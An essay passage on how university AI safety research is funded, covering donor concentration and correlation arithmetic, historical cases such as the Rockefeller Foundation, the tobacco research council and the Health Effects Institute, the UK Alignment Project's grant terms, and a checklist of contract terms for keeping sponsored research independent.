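Just before the listing, some people in the field were asking what would happen if the boom ended. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) published questions first written for a strategy meeting in October, with comments from about five people. The first question was how likely the frontier companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter quoted an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher.

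Anthropic's accounts show why a funder might withdraw. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is 13 times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Only $70 billion of that falls due within a year, and it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, so it is in no immediate trouble. But it is counting on revenue continuing to grow very fast to cover the later payments.

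A 10% chance of an 80% fall reduces the expected value of the founders' pledge by only 8%, but a laboratory would still have to pay its students if the fall happened. Austin Chen also asked how exposed the field's other donors are, and suspected that both Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI. One reply was that this might be fine, since money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had slowed down. That is plausible for research on the next frontier model, but the opposite is true for professorships, because a slowdown would give a permanent post time to matter.

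### How many funders a group really has

Two short calculations show how safe a group's income is. The first measures concentration. Take each funder's share of the income, square it, and add up the squares. For a group that gets 60% from one funder, 20% from another and 10% from each of two more:

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42

Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal funders that would be just as concentrated. For this group, that is 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4, although its website lists four funders. If the two largest depend on the same donor, the shares become 80%, 10% and 10%, and the number falls to 1.5.

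This mistake is easy to make with intermediary funders, which collect money from several donors and choose the projects themselves. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which just over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna (Berger (2026), *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Because one donor supplied about 80% of the money, Coefficient counts as roughly one and a half funders. The amount from other donors more than doubled that year, which is a move in the right direction.

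Grant decisions are also concentrated among a few people. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that between 30 and 60 people in the world decide on AI safety grants, and expects them soon to direct more than $1 billion a year, or at least about $17 million each on average. If most of them think university research is too slow, a professor who applies to five foundations could get the same objection from each.

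The second calculation measures how far the funders' gifts rise and fall together. Suppose a group has n funders of equal size, each funder's yearly gift typically strays from its average by a fraction v, and the correlation between any two of them is r. A correlation of 0 means the gifts vary independently, and 1 means they move in step. The total then varies by:

v × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

If five funders' gifts each vary by 50% and do so independently, the total varies by about 22% (0.5 × √(1 ÷ 5)). If the gifts have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the total varies by about 46% (0.5 × √(4.2 ÷ 5)), nearly as much as a single funder's gift.

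More donors of the same kind barely help. As n grows, the total's variation approaches v × √r, which here is 45%, and no number of AI millionaires will bring it lower. A funder whose money doesn't depend on AI shares does much more, as the same method shows when part of the income is a fixed salary budget from the university:

| Sources, all of equal size | Variation in total income |
|---|---|
| Five unrelated funders | 22% |
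| Five AI-linked funders (correlation 0.8) | 46% |
| Ten AI-linked funders (correlation 0.8) | 45% |
| Four AI-linked funders and one fixed salary budget | 37% |
| Three AI-linked funders and two fixed salary budgets | 28% |

The 50% and the 0.8 are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured either for AI safety donors. Foundations can smooth their giving by saving in good years, which would lower the 50%. But in 2022, two fortunes with little apparent connection shrank together. Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value that year, and in November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The collapse ended the FTX Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million that year, much of it to AI safety and related causes. The head of a research charity close to effective altruism told KSL that the movement has since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

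Public money also depends partly on AI share prices. New York collects a lot of tax from Wall Street, and university endowments own technology stocks. If the AI boom ended in a general recession, as some Anthropic employees apparently expect, states would cut their budgets in the same year that donors cut their grants. Public funding and donations would still be less correlated than donations from people who all own shares in the same few companies.

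Each additional funder adds administrative work because it requires its own application, budget and report. The Future of Humanity Institute's 308 emails were about a single small grant. A group of four professors is probably better off with five substantial sources that would fail for different reasons than with fifteen small ones.

### How molecular biology outgrew the Rockefeller Foundation

Molecular biology, which explains living things through the structure of their molecules, began with much the same problem. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation made the mathematician Warren Weaver director of its natural sciences programme. Weaver believed that the instruments of physics and chemistry could transform biology. He called this work "molecular biology" in the foundation's report for 1938, when hardly any biologists would have recognised the name.

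Weaver mostly paid for equipment, assistants and fellowships, and left universities to pay the professors. The grants gave biologists X-ray apparatus and ultracentrifuges, which separate large molecules by spinning them at high speed, and gave some physicists and chemists a reason to turn to biology. The historian Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), puts the foundation's spending on the programme in the United States between 1932 and 1959 at about $25 million.

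Max Perutz's career in Cambridge shows how public money took over from a foundation's. Perutz was trying to work out the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, by firing X-rays at its crystals. The method looked hopeless for so large a molecule. A Rockefeller grant paid for the work for eight years from 1939, when no public research council would have set up a unit for one scientist with an unsolved structure. In 1947 Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council set up a unit for Perutz and John Kendrew inside the university's physics laboratory, and Francis Crick joined it two years later. In 1962 the council opened a whole laboratory of molecular biology, and Perutz, Kendrew, Crick and James Watson all won Nobel Prizes that year.

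Public funding was larger in the United States, where the budget of the National Institutes of Health grew from about $8 million in 1947 to more than $1 billion in 1966. During the 1950s the Rockefeller Foundation could shift most of its attention elsewhere, mainly to agriculture, without harming the field.

Historians disagree about how much credit Weaver deserves. Most of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes for work on the molecular basis of genes in the 1950s and early 1960s had taken Rockefeller money at some point. But a foundation that supports most of the promising people in a field will have supported most of the winners, whether or not it helped them. In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am argued that the foundation had favoured physical instruments over biological ideas, and had turned down a proposed Cambridge institute that might have led to the new biology by another route. The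 foundation also had no part in the main cause of the public boom, the Second World War, which persuaded Congress that science was worth paying for.

AI safety's donors can still learn from the order of events. Rockefeller money kept people in universities, producing results, until governments were ready to spend. If Weaver had built separate institutes and closed them in 1945, far fewer professors would have been able to apply for the new grants. Biomedical engineering followed a similar path fifty years later with the Whitaker Foundation's money.

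Weaver's grantees depended on a single patron, but it had no commercial stake in their results. The Rockefeller fortune came from oil, and no discovery about haemoglobin could have hurt an oil company. AI safety has more donors, but many of them own shares in the AI companies that the research concerns, which is a serious disadvantage. Public money would give the field steadier support from a funder without those shares, although governments have interests of their own.

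### Endowing posts or paying for urgent research

Permanent academic posts are cheap compared with the sums donors have pledged, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be what keeps AI safety from having professors. Roughly 185 people worked on AI safety in universities in 2025. Endowing a post for each of them, at about $5 million per post, would cost $925 million, which is less than 1% of the value of the founders' pledge at the offer price. If that value fell by 80%, the pledge would still be worth $22 billion, enough to endow those posts more than twenty times over.

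Donors have good reasons to spend on other things first. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of new money is coming, a dollar given before it arrives is worth more than one given afterwards. Berger similarly advises donors who already have cash to fill the most urgent gaps now, because fewer will remain once the new donors arrive, and to build organisations able to use the later money. On that view, it would be a mistake to lock up scarce money in 2026 for a professor's salary in 2056.

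The argument is strong for the money available today and weaker for the money that arrives in 2028. If the new donors do appear, urgent projects may run short of good applicants before they run short of money, so an endowment would take little from them. Reich argues for giving to universities, which could absorb $100 million or even $1 billion fairly quickly. Industrialists founded some of the best universities during the first great wave of American philanthropy, Reich notes, yet technology donors have shown little interest. Asterisk's editor, Clara Collier, objected that student numbers are falling and small experimental colleges are struggling. Those are good reasons not to found a university, but they matter much less for a chair in an existing computer science department, where students are plentiful.

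An endowment also protects against the crash that worries Austin Chen, provided the university sells the shares. Suppose a donor gives $10 million of Anthropic stock, the endowment pays out 4.5% a year, and a post costs $225,000 a year. If the university holds the stock and the price falls by 80%, the remaining $2 million pays out $90,000 a year, less than half the cost of a post. If the university sells at once and diversifies, and the new investments fall by 30% in the same crash, the remaining $7 million pays out $315,000 a year. That would cover one post and part of another when grants were hardest to find.

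Governments can also take money from endowments, though not as easily as they can cancel a grant. Under a 2025 law, the United States taxes the investment income of its richest private universities at up to 8%. On a $5 million endowment that earns 7%, the tax would take at most $28,000 a year. Public universities don't pay the tax, so a donor who worries about it could choose one of them.

A third option lies between the endowment and the one-year grant. Paying for a post for ten years costs about $2.25 million before inflation, less than half the price of endowing it, and a university that had agreed to take over the salary afterwards would keep the post for good. With $10 million, a donor could do one of the following:

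| Use of $10 million | What it buys | If AI does most research by 2030 | If that takes until 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent research | 50 researchers for one year, at $200,000 each | Nearly all of it arrives in time | Nothing permanent |
| Posts for ten years | Four professors, with $1 million left for students | About three years of work from each | Four lasting posts, if the university keeps its promise |
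| Endowed chairs | Two professors | About three years of work from each | Two lasting posts, whatever the university does |

Unless a donor is sure that AI will transform research by 2030, the ten-year posts are the best buy, because they fund twice as many professors at once as the chairs do. They also bring in the university's own budget, which is the money least tied to AI in the calculation above. Their weak point is that they rely on a dean's promise of university money. In 2037 that dean will probably have left, and the university may have other uses for the money.

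## Terms that keep funded research independent

A dean's promise to take over a salary in 2037 is worth little unless the agreement includes it and somebody can enforce it. The same is true of a sponsor's promise not to interfere. Most sponsors probably mean it, but once a professor finds something that embarrasses the sponsor, the lawyers on both sides will go by the contract.

Five terms do most of the work. The table paraphrases a weak and a strong version of each.

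| Term | Weak wording | Strong wording | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks projects | The sponsor and the university agree on each project | A committee that the sponsor does not appoint decides, and the sponsor learns the outcome when the applicants do | Proposals to test the sponsor's products keep losing, or nobody submits them |
| Who can delay or block publication | The researcher needs the sponsor's written consent | The sponsor has 30 days to comment and can remove only its own confidential information | Finished papers never appear |
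| Who owns the data | The sponsor owns the data and supplies what it considers relevant | The university keeps everything behind a published result and can show it to an outside checker | Only the sponsor can rerun the analysis |
| When money can stop | Either side can end the grant on short notice | Only misconduct or the end of the project stops payment, an outsider settles disputes, and current students are safe until they finish | The money stops soon after an unwelcome result |
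| What the parties disclose | Authors follow each journal's rules | The university publishes the agreement, the amount and any personal ties | A journalist finds the connection first |

### Three agreements that failed

Donors usually give up control over a gift, but a gift agreement can let them keep some. In 2018, George Mason University released old agreements that had let donors, including the Charles Koch Foundation, help choose the professors whose posts they paid for. The university's president conceded that the agreements fell short of its standards of academic independence. Influence over an appointment matters more to a donor than influence over a project, because the professor may choose projects for thirty years.

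The best-known publication dispute began in the late 1980s, when Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare the thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions. Synthroid's manufacturer paid for the study under a contract that required the company's written consent for publication. Dong found that the cheaper drugs worked equally well and estimated that switching to them could save American patients $356 million a year. A leading medical journal accepted the paper, but Dong withdrew it shortly before it was due to appear in January 1995 because the company threatened legal action and the university would not defend her. The journal published it in 1997.

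A short delay in publication is reasonable. The US National Institutes of Health generally accepts 30 to 60 days, which gives a sponsor time to apply for a patent or spot a trade secret. An AI company may also have good reason to keep instructions for a dangerous attack out of a paper, but the contract should let someone other than the company decide whether the danger is real.

Facebook's work with academics shows why researchers need all the data. The company gave researchers a large dataset on how people shared links, but in 2021 it admitted that the data left out about half of its American users. A researcher at the University of Urbino had found the problem by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published separately. Without those figures, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

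A contract can also stop a later sponsor from gaining control of old results. CRANE's *Sub-Award Agreement* (2026), from a publicly funded research programme that Oxford coordinates, lets partners use one another's results in company-funded research only if the company gains no rights to those results. An AI safety group could use the same wording for its tests and datasets, so that a company paying for a new study would gain no rights to them.

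Disclosure is the least demanding of the five terms, but journals' rules do not ensure it, since most of the social media papers with company ties did not disclose them. Public funders are more open. UKRI can publish information about its awards and must answer freedom of information requests, whereas a contract with a company is usually much harder to see.

### How project choice served the tobacco companies

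American cigarette companies founded the Council for Tobacco Research in 1954, under another name, soon after studies linked smoking to lung cancer. They announced it in advertisements in more than 400 newspapers. It had many of the outward signs of independence, including a scientific advisory board of respected researchers and grants to people at leading universities.

The board mostly chose competent research. Much of it concerned how cancer begins in general, including the roles of genes and viruses, and a good study of genes doesn't show whether cigarettes are dangerous. The companies could point to millions of dollars of real science and tell the public that the question was still open.

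The companies also funded "special projects", which the board did not review as it reviewed ordinary grants. Company lawyers selected these projects, often because the results or the researcher might be useful in court. An independent committee therefore protects a field only if all of the sponsor's research money goes through it.

Freddy Homburger's experience shows how the other terms could fail too. In the early 1970s, Homburger used the council's money to expose hamsters to cigarette smoke, and found growths in the larynx. By his account, the council changed his grant to a contract partway through to control publication, and later warned that he would get no more money if his paper called the growths cancer. The council closed under the companies' 1998 settlement with the American states.

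### The Health Effects Institute

Vehicle makers also had a financial interest in research on whether their products harm people, but their arrangement turned out differently. A 1977 change to American law required them to test the health effects of exhaust fumes. According to Greenbaum's *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), the companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had poor relations, and each side produced research to defend its own position. In 1980, after talks between the agency's head and the companies' chief executives, the two sides launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to produce research that both could trust.

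The EPA and the main industry sponsors must both approve HEI's board, so neither can fill it with allies. The sponsors have no vote after that. The board appoints a Research Committee, which selects studies by open competition, and a separate Review Committee, which examines the results. People who chose a study may be reluctant to admit that it went badly, and the reviewers don't have that reason to defend it.

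Researchers can publish in journals, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran. HEI publishes all the results, positive or negative, with the Review Committee's commentary. This addresses the problem in the antidepressant trials, where much of the bias came from studies that were never published.

Sponsors influence the research priorities that HEI sets out in a plan every five years, and they can decline to renew their funding at that point. HEI takes no positions on policy because its board worries that people would read its later findings as support for those positions. A similar body for AI safety would have to leave advocacy, a large part of the field, to others.

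None of this is expensive. The EPA gave the Health Effects Institute (HEI) $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or roughly $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes the funding from the agency and the vehicle industry as typically balanced, so together they probably paid about $10 million a year. The industry's half comes from many companies. There were already 24 in 1986, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review of the institute for Congress.

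### Reanalysing the Six Cities study

HEI's hardest test concerned a 1993 study in which Harvard researchers followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences between people, they found the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this result when it proposed strict limits on fine particles, which would cost industry a great deal.

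Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the original data. The Harvard researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, and had reason to fear that a hostile analyst could try different methods until the result disappeared. But the critics couldn't be expected to accept such an expensive rule on trust. To resolve the dispute, HEI chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa, which got all the data without it becoming public.

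Krewski's team checked samples of the records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and found a programming error that had dropped about 1% of the follow-up time. It then repeated the original calculation and got 28% instead of 26%. The link between pollution and deaths mostly remained when the team used other statistical methods and tested other possible explanations, such as the cities' climate and medical services.

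The team also reanalysed a much larger study by the American Cancer Society. The results were similar, but in this study sulphur dioxide was also strongly linked to deaths, and allowing for it made the effect of particles look smaller. The reanalysis, which HEI published in 2000, therefore supported the regulator's main evidence but gave its critics a new argument. It could not prove that particles caused the deaths, because people in the six cities may have differed in ways nobody measured.

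AI safety has the same kind of dispute over confidential evidence. METR could see examples of monitoring failures at Anthropic that other researchers could not check. If the company and its critics had agreed on a board beforehand, it could appoint a university team to repeat the analysis and publish its conclusions. The company's secrets would stay private, and readers would not have to rely on one evaluator's judgement.

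### The Alignment Project's money and advisers

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the closest thing AI safety has to HEI, because governments, companies and charities all fund it. Its roughly 60 grants total over £27 million and usually range from £50,000 to £1 million each.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 42 countries, and 101 were shortlisted. Institute staff judged the first applications and helped the shortlisted researchers improve their plans, but a separate panel assessed the final versions. This division is sensible because people who have spent weeks improving a proposal tend to want it to succeed.

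Under the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may also score applications by its own criteria. A company could use that right to favour research that helps its products, even if the independent panel assessed the applications properly.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. It states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and pays for more projects that had already passed review. The dates support this for the first round, since the institute had planned to decide by November 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant on 19 February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. For a later round, the promise would be more convincing as a clause in a published agreement.

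OpenAI's share of the total is easy to work out:

£5.6 million ÷ £27 million = about 21%

If OpenAI had never joined, the remaining £21.4 million would have paid for about 48 average projects instead of 60. The project could have survived that loss, since it launched with £15 million before OpenAI took part. However, OpenAI supplied nearly half of the £12 million added since. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. If all four left in the same bad year for AI companies, the loss would be larger than 21%, but the announcements don't itemise the contributions needed to calculate it.

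So far, the interruption has come from the government. In DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the British government promised a second round in summer 2026. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A professor who had planned to renew a grant this year would have been disappointed even though no company had withdrawn.

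The project's website names seven expert advisers, who are to guide its direction and research focus:

- Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal
- Shafi Goldwasser, University of California, Berkeley
- Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon University
- Sydney Levine, Google DeepMind (listed as still to be confirmed)
- Andrea Lincoln, Boston University
- Marcelo Mattar, New York University
- Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research

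The list gives Kolter's university post but not his seat on OpenAI's board, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported months before OpenAI became a funder. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the first 60 grants. Advising on priorities is different from choosing grants, and nothing suggests that either of them acted improperly. In a field this small, it might be impossible to find a board of experts without any ties. The list could easily show those ties next to the names, and record who left the room when the panel discussed each application.

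### What the Alignment Project's grantees sign

Anyone can read the standard agreement for grants from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department. Other backers may use different terms, so the public can use that agreement to check the terms of only some of the 60 grants.

The DSIT agreement is good on ownership because universities own what their researchers produce, and the government gets a broad licence to use it. The agreement gives DSIT no general right to approve research papers, and it lets universities spend the grant on publishing results. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) tells applicants that any restrictions on publication will depend on the funder and the type of project, so a researcher with money from another backer needs to ask about restrictions before starting.

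The terms on withdrawal are much weaker. Under DSIT's agreement, either side can end the grant at any time with 30 working days' notice, or about six weeks. DSIT can also change the amount of the grant or the scope of the work, while the researcher can change nothing. DSIT pays monthly in arrears, so the university always spends the money before receiving it. If the researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

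One clause works against the advice to combine several funders. The university must tell DSIT about any other money it seeks for the project, and DSIT can refuse to let it accept that money. DSIT may want this power for good reasons, such as keeping out a hostile government, but the power could also stop a group from securing a second funder to keep the project going if DSIT withdrew.

DSIT can demand its money back if a member of the university's staff "brings the Authority into disrepute". A minister is unlikely to use this against a professor who criticises government policy, and the same agreement lets researchers spend the grant on giving evidence to Parliament. Still, a cautious university lawyer might advise the professor to keep quiet. An explicit exception for research findings and policy criticism would remove the doubt.

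Universities usually cannot negotiate these terms. The grants are also too short to cover a four-year doctorate. They suit a well-defined experiment by researchers who already have secure posts.

### Levies, advance payment and endowments

A compulsory levy could keep sponsors contributing, which better contract wording can't do. The law would require frontier AI companies to pay a small share of their revenue into a research fund. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $69 billion in the third quarter of 2026, judging by the size of its purchase commitments. A levy of 0.1% on that would raise $69 million a year, enough for about 300 posts at $225,000 each. A body of HEI's size would need about a seventh of that amount.

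In 1988, California voters added 25 cents to the tax on each pack of cigarettes and gave 5% of the proceeds to research on tobacco-related disease. The University of California administers the money, and cigarette companies had no say in which projects were funded, unlike at their own research council. Italy charges drug companies 5% of what they spend on promoting medicines to doctors and uses part of the money for independent drug trials.

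Levies also have weaknesses. California's legislature diverted some of the money from the state's tobacco levy to medical care in the 1990s, and campaigners had to go to court to get it back. Income from a levy also falls when the industry shrinks, so a levy on AI companies would protect researchers from a crash only if the fund saved money in good years.

Advance payment needs no new law. The sponsor pays the whole grant to the university at the start, and the university releases it year by year. Suppose a group has four doctoral students who each cost £40,000 a year, roughly the rate of public funding at York's doctoral centre. If a sponsor paying in instalments left after the first year of a four-year programme, the university would have to find £480,000 for the students to finish. With advance payment, the university would already have that money.

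The sponsor then loses an easy way to stop a project that is going badly. A fair compromise is to let the sponsor recover unspent money if the research ends early or an outside arbitrator finds serious misconduct, but not because the results are disappointing. Enough money for the students should be set aside first.

An irrevocable endowment protects independence most, since the donor cannot threaten to stop paying. But the donor also loses the power to object if the university changes the purpose of the post. In 1961, Charles and Marie Robertson gave Princeton $35 million to prepare graduate students for government careers. Their heirs sued in 2002, arguing that the university was spending the money on other things. The 2008 settlement cost Princeton about $90 million in legal fees and payments to a new foundation.

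An AI safety chair could avoid a fight like that by naming an independent trustee who can enforce its purpose, and a second university that receives the money if the first breaks the terms. The purpose should describe the harm to prevent and leave the methods open, because a chair in "aligning large language models" might be obsolete in fifteen years, while one in "preventing loss of human control over AI" would probably still make sense. For a group that needs money next year, advance payment is the most realistic of the three options.

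### If companies refuse or governments interfere

Some companies will respond to strong terms by taking their money to a university that asks for less. Universities could make this harder by agreeing on minimum terms, much as medical journals did when they began to require advance registration of trials. A few universities would still accept weaker terms, but a company that left several leading universities because they wouldn't let it block papers would have to explain why it wanted that right.

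Companies also accept strict terms when the alternative looks worse. Vehicle makers helped to create HEI after the law required them to test their emissions. Frontier AI companies face no similar duty to pay for outside research, so they can more easily refuse strict terms. A levy would require them to pay, but researchers would still need a separate law or the companies' consent to get access to unreleased models.

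The other objection is that governments have agendas too, and HEI's public sponsor is an example. In 2025, the EPA decided to eliminate its Office of Research and Development, according to *Dismantling of EPA*. HEI lists that office among its sponsors. The agency also closed a laboratory where volunteers breathed polluted air in sealed chambers while researchers monitored their health (E&E News' *RFK Jr. wants more air pollution research*). Jane Clougherty, a Drexel University professor who lost an EPA grant, had tenure, so she worried less about herself than about the field (SEJ's *EPA Research Cuts Stoke Fears Over Scientific Independence*).

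If the EPA stopped paying HEI, vehicle makers would supply most of its remaining funding. HEI's committees and publication rules would still distinguish it from the tobacco council, but no sponsor with opposing interests could object if the industry tried to weaken those safeguards. HEI is still operating, and its *Strategic Research Plan* (2025) gives high priority to keeping its budgets flexible.

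A new AI safety body could start with three kinds of funder, such as governments, companies, and charities that own no shares in AI companies, and cap each kind at 40% of its income. Governments and companies would still have agendas, but neither could close the body alone, and each would have a reason to report interference by the other.

### A checklist before signing

A sponsor's right to block publication is reason enough to refuse the money. Most other weak terms are tolerable in a small grant if the group has other income, and dangerous in one that pays for half its staff. A dean or researcher could go through these questions with the university's lawyers:

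- Can the sponsor reject a project or a job candidate, or appoint anyone who can?
- How many days can it delay a paper, and what exactly can it remove?
- Does the university hold enough data for a sceptical outsider to repeat the work?
- If payments stopped tomorrow, who would pay the current students, and until when?
- Can the sponsor reclaim money already spent, or veto support from another funder?
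- Does any clause about reputation or confidentiality cover research findings or criticism of the sponsor?
- Can the researcher take the grant to another university?
- If the money is for a permanent post, who can enforce its purpose in thirty years, and has the university promised in writing to pay any shortfall?
- Would both sides agree to publish the whole agreement today, including the amount and any personal ties?
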